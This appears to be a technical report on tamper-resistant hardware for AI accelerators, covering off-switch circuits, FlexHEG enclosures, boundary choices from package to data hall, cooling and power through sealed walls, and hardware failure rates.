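Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The main design needs only a public key in the chip, so an attacker who took the chip apart would find no secret to steal.

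The physical protection comes from the number of blocks. To use the chip without a license, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control. Suppose the attacker must alter 5,000 blocks, each alteration has an independent 99.9% chance of success, and any failure ruins the chip. The attacker would then have a 0.7% chance of ending up with a working chip.

But a single flaw could affect every block, so Petrie proposes mixing several block designs, including some that use different cryptography or none. Someone who stole the authorizer's private key could also unlock chips without touching them. Petrie recommends keeping that key in certified hardware security modules and requiring several parties to approve its use. This design therefore still needs protective enclosures, but around the authorizer's computers.

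Petrie lists an enclosure around the AI chip as one optional extra defense. He also argues that the features on advanced chips are too small for most common circuit-editing tools. jonathan h, who posted job openings for the enclosure company TamperSec on the forum LessWrong, disagreed that chips like the H100 are beyond the physical limits of such tools. He put the tools' resolution at about 7 nm and the chip's smallest features at 9 to 12 nm, though he got the feature sizes from an AI chatbot. If jonathan h is right, the off-switch depends more on the number of blocks.

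The design is mainly meant to stop a secret, well-funded project outside government, perhaps with a budget of $1 billion, from unlocking at least 10,000 chips. Petrie treats resisting a state as a more ambitious goal. The basic design controls only whether a chip can run. It doesn't keep anyone from reading a model's weights or show what the chip computed, so it couldn't replace FlexHEG for verifying past use.

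### What the designs assume, and how ready they are

Some proposals use protections that accelerators already have. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on an August 2024 workshop, describe hardware that could verify training, cluster configuration or a chip's location, or that could require a license to operate. Some of these functions might need only software updates. But they list protection against well-resourced physical attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge, so a software update alone wouldn't be enough for an agreement between rivals.

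Ansari compares three ways to measure a chip's computation:

| Design | Physical protection it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | One enclosure around the chip and guarantee processor | A single point of failure |
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of separate blocks | No single tamper-proof boundary around the blocks |
| Existing performance counters | Whatever the chip already has | Firmware can access the counters, which engineers designed for debugging |

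He recommends adapting the existing counters for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and developing FlexHEG-style enclosures for international verification. This seems sensible, although he notes that nobody has worked out how much performance a chip would lose if all its data had to pass through a guarantee processor.

Ansari also rates each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. In April 2026, he rated FlexHEG's verifiable claims, on-chip metering and embedded off-switches as requiring research and development, which he defines as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. He rated physical inspections of data centers as currently deployable.

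### What people have funded and built

Researchers have built some early FlexHEG hardware. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described an effort to build and test a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They didn't intend it to meet all of FlexHEG's security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne cited a prototype that monitored an accelerator's power use from outside. That prototype is consistent with Ansari's rating if he meant a prototype secure enough for governance, since measuring power doesn't show that a device can resist tampering.

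The largest known funding round was in late 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, including $1.2 million for Amodo Design, $1.3 million for two projects at Earendil, about $1 million for university researchers outside Mila, a Canadian AI institute, and $461,000 for TamperSec. The fund warned that some grants might not happen. Longterm Wiki lists a separate $500,000 grant to Saturn Data for FlexHEG prototypes. Even if every grant went ahead, the total would be $4.6 million, less than half the low end of the $10–100 million that Petrie and Aarne envisaged for a major development effort.

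TamperSec says it develops secure enclosures for AI hardware. Its recruitment post described a product that prevents nanometer-scale modifications to chips, but the company was still looking for an engineer to design and prototype the tamper-detection layers. The post gave no test results.

The closest thing to a tested component is probably the anti-tamper radio described earlier, which Shaygan Tabar and colleagues consider suitable for retrofitting.

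There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has built a complete FlexHEG device, an AI chip with embedded security blocks, or an enclosure that disables a data-center accelerator when someone breaks in.

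## Where to draw the boundary: package, board, server, rack or hall

The designer of an enclosure for AI accelerators first has to decide how much to put inside it. A smaller enclosure leaves more signals outside that need encryption, while a larger one gives an attacker more accelerators per successful breach, which this section calls the *breach yield*. The figures below assume the layout of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has two accelerators on each board, four in each server and 72 in the rack.

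### The package

The package contains the accelerator's silicon and its fast memory. In an H100, about 3 terabytes pass between the two every second, over three times as much as NVLink carries. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take about 11% of the chip's computing power. A boundary around the whole package makes that encryption unnecessary, but all data leaving the package still needs to be encrypted, including data sent over NVLink and to the server's main processor.

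Protecting only the package wouldn't be enough for current Nvidia accelerators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI labs against the most capable states, points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. That processor is outside the package. The draft calls for accelerators to control both functions themselves.

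AMD announced a chip with a built-in tamper sensor in November 2026. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD bonds a second piece of silicon carrying sensors over the entire back of its Versal TR chips. The back is useful to attackers because infrared light passes through silicon. If someone damages or removes the sensor layer, the chip won't start. Two months earlier, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) had advised customers with older chips and a high risk of physical attack to consider enclosures or coatings that block access to the back.

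AMD expects to have samples of its tamper-resistant Versal chips in the second half of 2027 and to start production in the first half of 2028. These embedded chips peak at 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a fifth of the H100's peak. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists defense, critical infrastructure, financial technology and data-center networking as the target markets. A chip like this could plausibly serve as a guarantee processor. Putting a sensor layer on an accelerator would be harder, because the layer would cover the back of the chip, where most of the heat leaves.

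A package boundary has to cover more than the back of one chip. AMD (2025) disclosed that some of its older packages with several pieces of silicon pass unencrypted configuration data between them, which someone who takes the package apart can read. The power supply is outside the package, so an attacker can disturb the chip's voltage without opening anything. The Versal TR has an additional detector for such disturbances, including simultaneous ones on two supply lines.

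Petrie and Aarne think tampering with a chip's logic would probably take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which can edit circuits. Each breach gives an attacker one accelerator. The manufacturer has to build a boundary at this level, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that changes to leading designs take one to four years.

### The board

A board-level boundary adds the power circuitry, which makes the voltage harder to disturb, and in the GB200 it also adds the main processor. Connections to other boards still need encryption. ServeTheHome's report on the Hot Chips 2026 conference lists the physical threats that AMD plans for in another of its chips, including tapped data lines and swapped network, storage or accelerator cards. A board-level enclosure would cover the lines within the board, but not cards plugged in from outside.

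An attacker would need a way to avoid the enclosure's sensors, as well as fine drills, probes and soldering equipment, which a well-equipped electronics laboratory would have. Each breach would give the attacker two accelerators. The accelerator's manufacturer or the board maker would almost certainly have to help with the enclosure, because it must fit closely around connectors and coolers. Building it into new boards would therefore take about as long as changing the package.

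### The server

A boundary around the server also encloses the network controllers and the management computer, so all the parts that Petrie and Aarne consider most suitable for a retrofitted guarantee processor are inside. NVLink connections still cross the boundary to reach the rack's switches. Some switches compute on the data they carry, so they have to decrypt it. Petrie and Aarne say these switches would need guarantee processors too, and the switches would presumably also need enclosures.

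An attacker could open an ordinary server with a screwdriver, so protection depends on added seals or sensors. Each breach yields four accelerators. A third party could build the enclosure to standard server dimensions, with the operator's cooperation but less help from the chipmaker.

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure for accelerators could be ready to deploy within one to three years. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research problem.

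### The rack

In an NVL72, the switches are in the same rack as the accelerators, so NVLink traffic never leaves the rack. Only traffic to the rest of the data center needs encryption, which takes much less computing power than encrypting NVLink.

But the rack has a lot of surface to protect. One that is 0.6 m wide, 1.2 m deep and 2.2 m high has an outer surface of about 9 m², more than 500 times the area of the capacitive envelope described earlier. An attacker who finds one weak spot gets access to 72 accelerators, possibly with tools as simple as those for opening a server.

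Rack makers and data-center operators could build a tamper-evident rack without redesigning the servers. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be faster to develop for that reason, so the rack might be ready early in their one-to-three-year range. But technicians would have to open it more often than a smaller enclosure, because it contains more parts that can fail.

Thiergart and colleagues already call for shielded racks around systems that hold the most sensitive models. That shielding keeps radio emissions in but wouldn't necessarily reveal that someone had opened the rack.

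### The hall

The whole building can also be the enclosure. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed combining attestations from the chips with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can watch and door controls whose records they can check. He said that much of the technology already existed, but that there were no precise standards an agreement could refer to.

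Only the building's outside connections need encryption, and there are few enough of them to limit how fast data leaves through them. Thiergart and colleagues propose setting this limit in hardware. At 1 megabit per second, for example, copying out a 1-terabyte model would take about 93 days, though someone could still carry out a drive.

A boundary around the hall could be in place soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of data-center entrances as highly feasible in less than two years and cites the START treaty as a precedent. Existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them, but inspectors would more likely install their own cameras, pointed at the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes converting existing data centers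 with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities and consolidating clusters below 1,000 at fewer sites.

### From trusting materials to trusting people

A mesh reacts the same way to anyone who drills through it, but a hall has to admit technicians, who come in every day and have good reasons to open servers. Someone has to decide who may enter, supervise them, keep the records and watch the video. An attacker can bribe or deceive the people who do this work, or may already employ them.

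Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce this risk with interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in, and a rule that two cleared people must always be present. They still doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough to withstand a major intelligence service. Their draft also lets the company's own security chief approve the facility, which is reasonable when the company wants to keep spies out. An outside inspector would need a different arrangement because the company itself is under suspicion.

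Inspectors can also be deceived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already smuggled to China. One defendant allegedly impersonated a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of visitors and staff and confirming that the equipment works. Verifying a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically would be stronger than reading its sticker.

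AI can now generate a convincing live video feed of a compliant facility, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing every camera in view of another and adding laser scanners that detect movement independently. They would prefer to use the IAEA's cameras, but these aren't sold commercially. Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras from their most secure areas. The rule is aimed at conferencing equipment, but inspectors' cameras would probably need an exception.

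Small boundaries also depend on people, but mostly on those who design and make the chip and could add a backdoor.

### An example with 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a data center has 10,000 accelerators in one hall, and its owner wants to tamper with 100 of them. Suppose also that inspectors choose boundaries to examine at random and always recognize a breach in any boundary they examine.

| Boundary | Number to build | Breaches to reach 100 accelerators | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding a breach |
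|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 10,000 | 100 | About 290 |
| Board | 5,000 | 50 | About 290 |
| Server | 2,500 | 25 | About 280 |
| Rack | 139 | 2 | 108 |
| Hall | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of inspections falls much more slowly than the number of boundaries. With racks, the owner needs to breach only two, so inspectors have to examine most of the racks to be confident of finding a breached one. Each inspection also covers a much larger surface.

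If inspections miss half of all breaches, and the misses are independent, examining every rack gives only a 75% chance of detection. Examining 600 packages gives about 95%, because the owner has left evidence in 100 packages. But inspecting a package means opening a server and removing a cooler, so sampling hundreds is practical only if the packages have a built-in way to signal damage. If the boundary is the package, board or server, the switches could add about 1,250 more enclosures, since an NVL72 rack has nine switch trays.

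### The case for small boundaries, and for large ones

A small boundary makes an attacker repeat the work for each unit. If breaching a package costs $20,000, breaching a rack would have to cost $1.44 million to give each accelerator the same protection, and breaching a hall would have to cost $200 million. An attacker could probably corrupt a few guards for much less than $200 million. A protected package also stays protected when someone moves it to another building.

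This argument is weaker for theft. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed encryption scheme, each accelerator uses a single key for everything it sends and shares that key with every recipient. An attacker who breached one recipient could read or forge its senders' traffic, so the breach yield understates what the attacker gains.

Large boundaries are easier to retrofit, and they don't interfere with the fastest connections. Inspectors can also improve a hall's cameras or procedures after discovering a weakness, while a flaw in a package may affect every chip of that design until newer chips replace them.

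Large boundaries are the realistic choice for an agreement in the next two or three years, and they may be adequate against a covert adversary. Only a boundary that travels with the accelerator and disables it could help against an overt adversary, and smaller boundaries are better suited to that.

### Nested boundaries

A designer can use several boundaries at once, such as a monitored hall of sealed servers containing packages with their own sensors. Petrie and Aarne recommend this layering partly because an outer enclosure makes it harder to get tools to the inner one. A focused ion beam machine won't fit inside a server, so an attacker would have to take the accelerator out, past the seals and cameras.

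Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting past each of two layers unnoticed. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting past both is 4%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a single weakness, such as a corrupt official who controls both layers, defeats both. The attacker's chance rises to 13.6%. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would reduce it only to 10.7%, while removing the shared weakness would return it to 4%.

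Layers are more likely to fail independently if they use different physical principles and come from different suppliers, and if different people hold their keys and inspect them. Thiergart and colleagues apply this to network links by requiring two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series. Baker and colleagues go further and combine technical checks with whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence, none of which relies on an enclosure.

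A seal on a rack and a camera above it aren't independent if the same guard can replace the seal and delete the video. They also stop being useful at the same moment if the host state expels the inspectors. An automatic response in the package would still work after that, provided it doesn't need anyone outside to trigger it.

### The five boundaries compared

The times below run from the start of serious work. Those for the server and rack are for tamper evidence only.

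| Boundary | Signals to encrypt | What an attacker needs | Accelerators per breach | Who has to cooperate | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | NVLink, processor link and network | Chip-laboratory equipment | 1 | Chipmaker | 1–4 years for new designs |
| Board | NVLink, links to other boards and network | Electronics laboratory | 2 | Chipmaker or board maker | 1–4 years for new designs |
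| Server | NVLink and network | Ordinary tools and a way past seals or sensors | 4 | Server maker or third party, and operator | 1–3 years |
| Rack | Network | Ordinary tools and a way past seals or sensors | 72 | Rack maker and operator | 1–3 years, probably toward the early end |
| Hall | Outside connections | Insiders, false identities or faked video | Up to 10,000 in the example | Operator, host state and inspectors | Under 2 years for monitored entrances |

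## Getting heat, power and data through a sealed boundary

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so an enclosure around AI accelerators has to let out about as much heat as it takes in power. A conventional security module mostly avoids this by using very little power. By the estimate given earlier, a processor potted in resin can dissipate about 30 watts, while the newest accelerators use up to 60 times as much.

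### How much power the 2026 generation uses

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 links 72 Rubin accelerators in one rack, as the older GB200 NVL72 does with Blackwell chips. In a June 2026 datasheet, Nvidia projected the performance of a related four-accelerator system assuming 1,800 W per accelerator, compared with 700 W for its GH200. When Petrie and Aarne set out the requirements for FlexHEG in April 2025, the most they had to plan for was 1,200 W.

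A whole rack uses up to 240 kW, according to server maker GIGABYTE's specification, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives the load on its liquid cooling as 227 kW. At 1,800 W each, the accelerators would account for about 130 kW of that, and processors, memory, switches and network controllers would use the rest.

Nvidia says a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 Rubin accelerators, or 2.5 kW of facility power per accelerator. A 240 kW rack implies a higher figure, 3.3 kW per accelerator, presumably because the racks don't all draw their maximum at once, but the enclosure still has to handle the maximum.

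### A mesh between the chip and its cooler

Petrie and Aarne write that the boundary can run between the chip and its *cold plate*, the metal block that coolant flows through, or can enclose both.

The first option depends on how well the mesh conducts heat. A flat layer has a thermal resistance of

*R* = *t* / (*kA*)

where *t* is its thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. Suppose the mesh is a polymer film 0.2 mm thick with a conductivity of 0.2 W/m·°C, and the chip has an area of 8 cm², close to the largest single piece of silicon that chipmakers can produce. The resistance is then 0.0002 / (0.2 × 0.0008), or 1.25 °C per watt.

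A 25-watt chip under this film would run 31 °C hotter, which a designer might accept. A 1,200-watt chip would in theory run 1,500 °C hotter, so it would fail almost immediately. Nvidia's recent accelerators spread their heat over two large pieces of silicon, which would halve the increase to 750 °C, but they would still fail.

Nvidia designed Vera Rubin for coolant that enters at 45 °C. If the silicon has to stay below, say, 85 °C, it can be at most 40 °C hotter than the incoming coolant. At 1,800 W, that allows a total thermal resistance of 0.022 °C per watt between the chip and the coolant, and the polymer film alone has 56 times as much.

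The table shows the calculated temperature increase for several layers over 8 cm², using typical conductivities.

| Layer | Conductivity (W/m·°C) | Increase at 25 W | Increase at 1,200 W | Increase at 1,800 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mm polymer | 0.2 | 31 °C | 1,500 °C | 2,250 °C |
| 0.025 mm polymer | 0.2 | 4 °C | 188 °C | 281 °C |
| 0.1 mm polymer with conductive filler | 2 | 1.6 °C | 75 °C | 113 °C |
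| 0.2 mm silicon | 150 | 0.04 °C | 2 °C | 3 °C |

Making the polymer thinner is impractical, because the film would have to be less than half a micrometer thick to add no more than 5 °C at 1,800 W.

Silicon conducts heat well enough that sensor layers like the one AMD bonds to the back of its Versal TR chips look promising. But attaching the sensor with a 0.025 mm layer of thermal paste with a conductivity of 5 W/m·°C would add about 11 °C at 1,800 W, nearly four times as much as the silicon. The manufacturer would therefore want to bond the sensor directly to the chip, which a third party couldn't easily do to a finished accelerator.

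A polymer mesh can still carry heat if its area is large enough. The 0.2 mm film would add only 5 °C at 1,800 W if the heat were spread over 0.36 m², a square with 60 cm sides. In IBM's patent *Tamper-respondent assembly with protective wrap(s) over tamper-respondent sensor(s)*, heat from a small module flows out through the mesh to an outer metal case. Four 1,800 W accelerators in one server tray would need 1.44 m² of mesh, roughly twice the combined area of the tray's top and bottom.

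### Letting liquid carry the heat out

The alternative is to put the boundary around the cold plate and let liquid carry the heat across it. The heat that flowing water removes is

*Q* = *ṁc*Δ*T*

where *ṁ* is the mass of water per second, *c* is its specific heat (about 4,186 J/kg·°C) and Δ*T* is how much it warms up. If the water warms by 10 °C, removing 1,200 W takes 0.029 kg per second, or about 1.7 liters a minute. An 1,800 W accelerator needs 2.6 liters a minute, and a 227 kW rack needs about 325.

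The next table applies the same 10 °C increase to air and water. The tray column counts only the accelerators, so a real tray would need more of everything listed.

| | One accelerator | Four accelerators in a tray | Whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1.8 kW | 7.2 kW | 227–240 kW |
| Water | 2.6 liters/min | 10 liters/min | 325–344 liters/min |
| Pipe bore, with water at 2 m/s | 5 mm | 10 mm | About 60 mm |
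| Air | 0.15 m³/s | 0.6 m³/s | 19–20 m³/s |
| Current at 54 volts | 33 A | 133 A | 4,200–4,400 A |

### Pipes through the wall, or a closed loop inside it

The simplest arrangement runs two pipes through the enclosure, one for cold water and one for warm. A 10 mm pipe is a large opening compared with the needles and drills that tamper sensors are supposed to detect. The metal of the pipe and cold plate separates the water from the electronics, so that metal becomes part of the tamper boundary, but a mesh around the outside of the enclosure doesn't monitor it.

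Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting the pipe with an internal layer that lets liquid through but blocks tools. The layer would need careful design because fine passages can clog and make the pumps work harder.

Their other suggestion is a closed loop, in which coolant stays inside the enclosure and passes its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger at the wall. No liquid crosses the boundary, so someone who got into the building's pipes would still have to get through the exchanger's metal plates. A hole in a plate would connect the two loops, and if the designer kept them at different pressures, a sensor could detect the change.

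The exchanger leaves the inner coolant slightly warmer than the water outside. Data centers already accept this difference in the units that separate a building's water from its racks' coolant. GIGABYTE lists one that handles 1,800 kW with an *approach temperature* of 4 °C, meaning that the coolant going to the racks is 4 °C warmer than the water coming in from the building. If an exchanger in the enclosure performed as well, the operator could supply water at 41 °C instead of 45 °C to compensate.

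The closed loop would also have to fit in the tray. An exchanger that transfers 4,000 W per square meter for each degree of temperature difference, a plausible figure for a compact design, would need 0.45 m² of plates for four accelerators. Stacked closely, the plates would take up about a liter. The pump would use perhaps 40 watts, well under 1% of the accelerators' power. On these figures, a closed loop is thermally feasible. Its main drawbacks are that a tray has little spare room and that nobody could replace a failed pump without opening the enclosure.

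A closed loop around a whole rack would be closer to existing equipment. Supermicro offers a cooling unit that sits inside the rack, so the rack's coolant could stay within the boundary and only the building's water would cross it. The designer would then have to monitor two 60 mm pipes per rack instead of two small ones per tray.

### Vents that let air through

Air carries much less heat than water. Removing 240 kW with air that warms by 10 °C would take about 20 m³ of air per second. Even if the whole front of a rack were open, the air would have to move at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h.

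Vera Rubin's server trays have no fans and are cooled entirely by liquid. Anti-tamper radio might also be more reliable in these trays, since they have no internal hoses or cables that could move and change the radio pattern. Older servers and the power supplies still need air cooling. Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes a 110 kW unit with its own fans. If the power shelves were 97% efficient, those supplying a 240 kW rack would give off about 7 kW of heat, so a sealed rack would need vents for the shelves or a boundary that left them outside.

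A vent can block a straight probe with sharply turning passages or with two perforated panels whose holes don't line up. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metallized foam, which has no line of sight through it, and monitoring the foam's particular shape by radio. Götte and Scheuermann's rotating mesh also lets air through.

Vents also have to contain radio waves, both to isolate an anti-tamper radio from outside interference and to stop emissions that might reveal what the processors are doing. A metal honeycomb can do this because a narrow tube blocks waves below a *cutoff frequency*. For a round tube of diameter *d*, this is approximately

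*f* = 0.586*c* / *d*

where *c* is here the speed of light. Tubes 5 mm wide have a cutoff of about 35 GHz, well above the 9 GHz maximum of Staat and colleagues' system. Waves below the cutoff fade quickly along the tube. At 9 GHz, a tube 10 mm long would in theory weaken them by about 62 decibels, a factor of more than a million in power.

Staat and colleagues drilled hundreds of 2.5 mm holes in the lids of their test cases, and the holes had a negligible effect on the shielding at wavelengths of 3 to 14 cm.

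A thin needle could still pass through a honeycomb's straight tubes, so the honeycomb has to be combined with foam, a second panel or a sensor. The calculation also assumes that the tubes are empty. A metal wire running through a tube gives radio waves a path with no cutoff frequency, so designers can't route ordinary cables through a honeycomb vent.

### Power conductors

Power is physically easier to get across a boundary than coolant because copper conductors fill the holes they pass through. GIGABYTE's rack specification lists a single 54-volt bar rated at 5,000 A. At a moderate current density, 4,400 A would need a copper bar about 3 cm square.

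Currents are much larger near the chip. An accelerator's silicon runs at roughly 1 volt, so at 1,800 W its package takes in about 1,800 A through many contacts. A mesh can't easily wrap around all of them. It's simpler to enclose the circuits that convert 54 volts to 1 volt, which favors a boundary around the board or something larger.

The conductors can also leak information, because a processor's power use varies with what it is computing. Private Machines, one of the two companies that sell Level 4 devices, filters the power lines into its enclosure. Its *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2021) puts the signal an attacker could observe at 100 to 350 decibels below the computer's true power use.

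Slow changes in power draw are harder to hide at an accelerator's scale. Smoothing out a 7.2 kW swing for one second would take 7,200 joules of stored energy, or a capacitor of about 35 farads if the supply voltage could fall only from 54 to 50 volts. Vera Rubin racks already contain capacitors that cushion sudden changes in load, though Nvidia added them to help the power supply. An inspector might prefer some of the variation to stay visible, since power use can help check what a cluster is doing.

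### Optical and copper links

Each Vera Rubin tray has eight 800 Gb/s network ports, two 400 Gb/s ports, a management port and four NVLink connectors, according to GIGABYTE. A rack's 18 trays therefore have 180 high-speed network ports. Traffic is much heavier inside the rack, where NVLink carries 216 terabytes per second, than on the network, which carries 32.4, according to Nvidia's product page.

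Optical fiber is the easiest link to protect. Glass doesn't conduct electricity, so a fiber can pass through a narrow metal tube that blocks radio waves the way one cell of a honeycomb does. The circuits that convert electrical signals to light would have to be inside the boundary, because otherwise the copper leading to them would cross it.

A copper link is harder to protect because it can carry unwanted radio signals out of the enclosure along with the data. Designers filter high frequencies out of power lines, but high-speed data needs those frequencies. They would instead have to give each data cable a continuous metal shield and connect the shield to the enclosure wall all the way around.

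Signals can also enter through a circuit board. *Tamper-proof electronic packages with two-phase dielectric fluid* (Campbell, David and colleagues, 2018), an IBM patent, describes signal lines that enter sideways between two mesh layers inside a board and then turn upward into the protected space, which avoids a straight opening. High-speed signal lines can run between two grounded metal layers.

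The trays also have a USB serial port, which technicians normally use for maintenance. A similar port gave a researcher access to the Yomani XR payment terminal, so the designer should disable this one or keep it inside the boundary.

All these links still need encryption outside the enclosure, and for NVLink that is likely to be a bigger engineering problem than passing the link through the wall.

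### Pressure and leaks as tamper signals

A cooling system can also help detect tampering. Because tamper sensors can impede heat transfer, Campbell and colleagues' patent describes an enclosure filled with a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity and boils at the hot components. The vapor rises, condenses on a cooler surface and drips back.

When a pure liquid shares a sealed space with its vapor, the temperature determines the pressure. A busier processor raises both together along a known curve. If someone makes a hole, air can get in or vapor can escape, and the pressure no longer matches the temperature. A monitor would work like this:

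1. It measures the fluid's temperature and pressure.
2. It calculates the pressure that an intact enclosure should have at that temperature.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it treats this as an intrusion.

This design is clever because ordinary changes in workload shouldn't trigger the alarm. The design may respond slowly when the pressures inside and outside are nearly equal, since little gas would then flow through a small hole. The patent combines it with a conventional mesh, which would cover that weakness.

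The vapor can condense on the mesh or on metal fins in front of it. Heat then crosses the mesh over most of the enclosure's surface instead of a few square centimeters, though a tray of accelerators would still have the area problem described above. Alternatively, one tube can carry the vapor to a condenser outside the enclosure and a second can return the liquid. That could remove far more heat, but it brings back the problem of protecting pipes.

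Another IBM patent, *Tamper-respondent assemblies with porous heat transfer element(s)* (Zhang, Higby and colleagues, 2023), describes a sealed compartment inside the enclosure's metal wall. A porous element carries heat across the compartment, and a sensor monitors the pressure inside. Drilling through the wall would let gas in or out, changing the pressure.

Even a good conductor would need a large area to keep the temperature rise small. If the element were 2 mm thick with an effective conductivity of 100 W/m·°C, 1,800 W would add 45 °C over 8 cm² but only 3.6 °C over 100 cm². The monitor would also have to correct for temperature, because warming a sealed gas from 20 °C to 60 °C raises its pressure by about 14%, which could otherwise trigger a false tamper alarm.

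Liquid-cooled AI systems already have leak sensors, and Nvidia's *DGX GB200 User Guide* (2025) has a section on leak detection. A leak is weaker evidence of tampering than a broken mesh, because coolant seals and fittings fail on their own. It would be sensible to check a leak alarm against the other sensors before doing anything irreversible.

### What companies have built

The IBM patents show that engineers have thought about cooling protected electronics, but a patent isn't evidence that a device works. The accelerator calculations above are estimates, and they leave out practical problems such as uneven heating and the space fittings take up.

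The closest product is Private Machines' ENFORCER, which contains a whole server motherboard. A tamper-sensing membrane completely surrounds the inner metal box, and all connections, including power, run through two ribbon cables. HashiCorp's partner product page, *Private Machines*, calls the ENFORCER SRX1 the world's first Level 4 certified "cloud-ready server".

The certificate covers only a small security chip that stores keys and monitors the membrane. In its policy for the ENFORCER R1, Private Machines excludes the motherboard from the certification and says it has to stay switched off. Turning the motherboard on invalidates the certificate permanently, and a status light turns blue to show this. The certificate therefore provides no evidence about the enclosure with a working server inside it. The compatible motherboards have at most 16 processor cores, and their processors probably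 use no more than about 100 watts.

Staat and colleagues tested tamper detection in a running, air-cooled server with two processors. Manufacturers have separately built racks that remove 240 kW of heat. But there appears to be no public test of a tamper-sensing enclosure around even one running accelerator that uses a kilowatt or more.

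## Hardware failures and repairs inside sealed enclosures

Even if an enclosure can let out a kilowatt of heat, the hardware inside will sometimes break, and the walls that protect it from attackers also stop technicians from reaching it. How much this matters depends on how often someone has to reach inside. Operators publish many failure statistics, but most count interruptions to training jobs rather than the times a technician opens a server.

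### What the fleet studies measure

When thousands of accelerators train one model together, a fault in any of them can stop the whole job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs. Meta attributed about 78% of them to hardware, including 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory.

Newer figures are available for three other fleets. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) covers a cluster of Nvidia B200s, and *SIGMA* (Microsoft Research, 2025) covers a new type of accelerator that Microsoft had just started using. The last column of the table converts their results to a common unit, assuming eight GPUs per server in Meta's newer job.

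| Fleet | Period | What counts as a failure | Failures per 100 accelerators per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 54 days | Unexpected interruption of the job | 17 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Recurring job, published in 2026 | Interruption of the job | About 10 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 55 days in 2025 | Recorded failure, including slowdowns | 22 |
| Microsoft, over 1,600 accelerators | First phase of deployment, 2025 | System disruption | Up to 126 |

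Meta's newer job had fewer interruptions per GPU than Llama 3. Memory was now the largest cause, at 22.9%, while faulty GPU computation, previously the main cause, had fallen to 7.4%. Network switches and cables caused 5.3%. Cooling caused 2 of the 678 interruptions, but this may not hold for racks with more pumps, hoses and fittings. Salpekar and colleagues also report a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, or about 29 per 100 GPUs per year, so the newer job's lower rate is not evidence of a steady improvement.

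Network links seem fairly reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their rack switches failed each month, or about 0.7% a year. Technicians can replace a cable outside a sealed server without opening the server.

Counts of memory errors are much less useful for estimating how many devices need replacing, because one permanent fault can produce many errors. *RangeGuard* (2026), for example, cites a Huawei study of 15,000 accelerators that found an average of 35 memory errors per device per month.

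### Faults that need a technician

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that first need a reset, repair or replacement. For a sealed enclosure, the important distinction is whether fixing the failure requires opening it. An operator can reset a GPU or reboot a server remotely, so only repair and replacement do.

Many faults don't need a technician. Ten of the 17 failures at Lablup came with an Nvidia error code that has a specified first response. That response was to restart the software in two cases, reset the GPU in six, and reboot the server in two. A reset doesn't always work, so some of these failures may still have ended in a repair.

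*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that restarting the job on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 256 GPUs in which restarts resolved 73% of failures. ByteDance resolved another 32.5% by removing machines from the job, but this is not a repair rate, because ByteDance removes suspect machines before finding the exact fault. In one case it removed six machines, and days of testing showed that two of them were defective.

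*ReviveMoE* (2026) gives a figure closer to a rate of physical repairs. It cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If these are percentages of eight-accelerator servers, which is uncertain, they equal 3–7.5% per accelerator per year. The repair rate would be lower, since not every failure needed the vendor.

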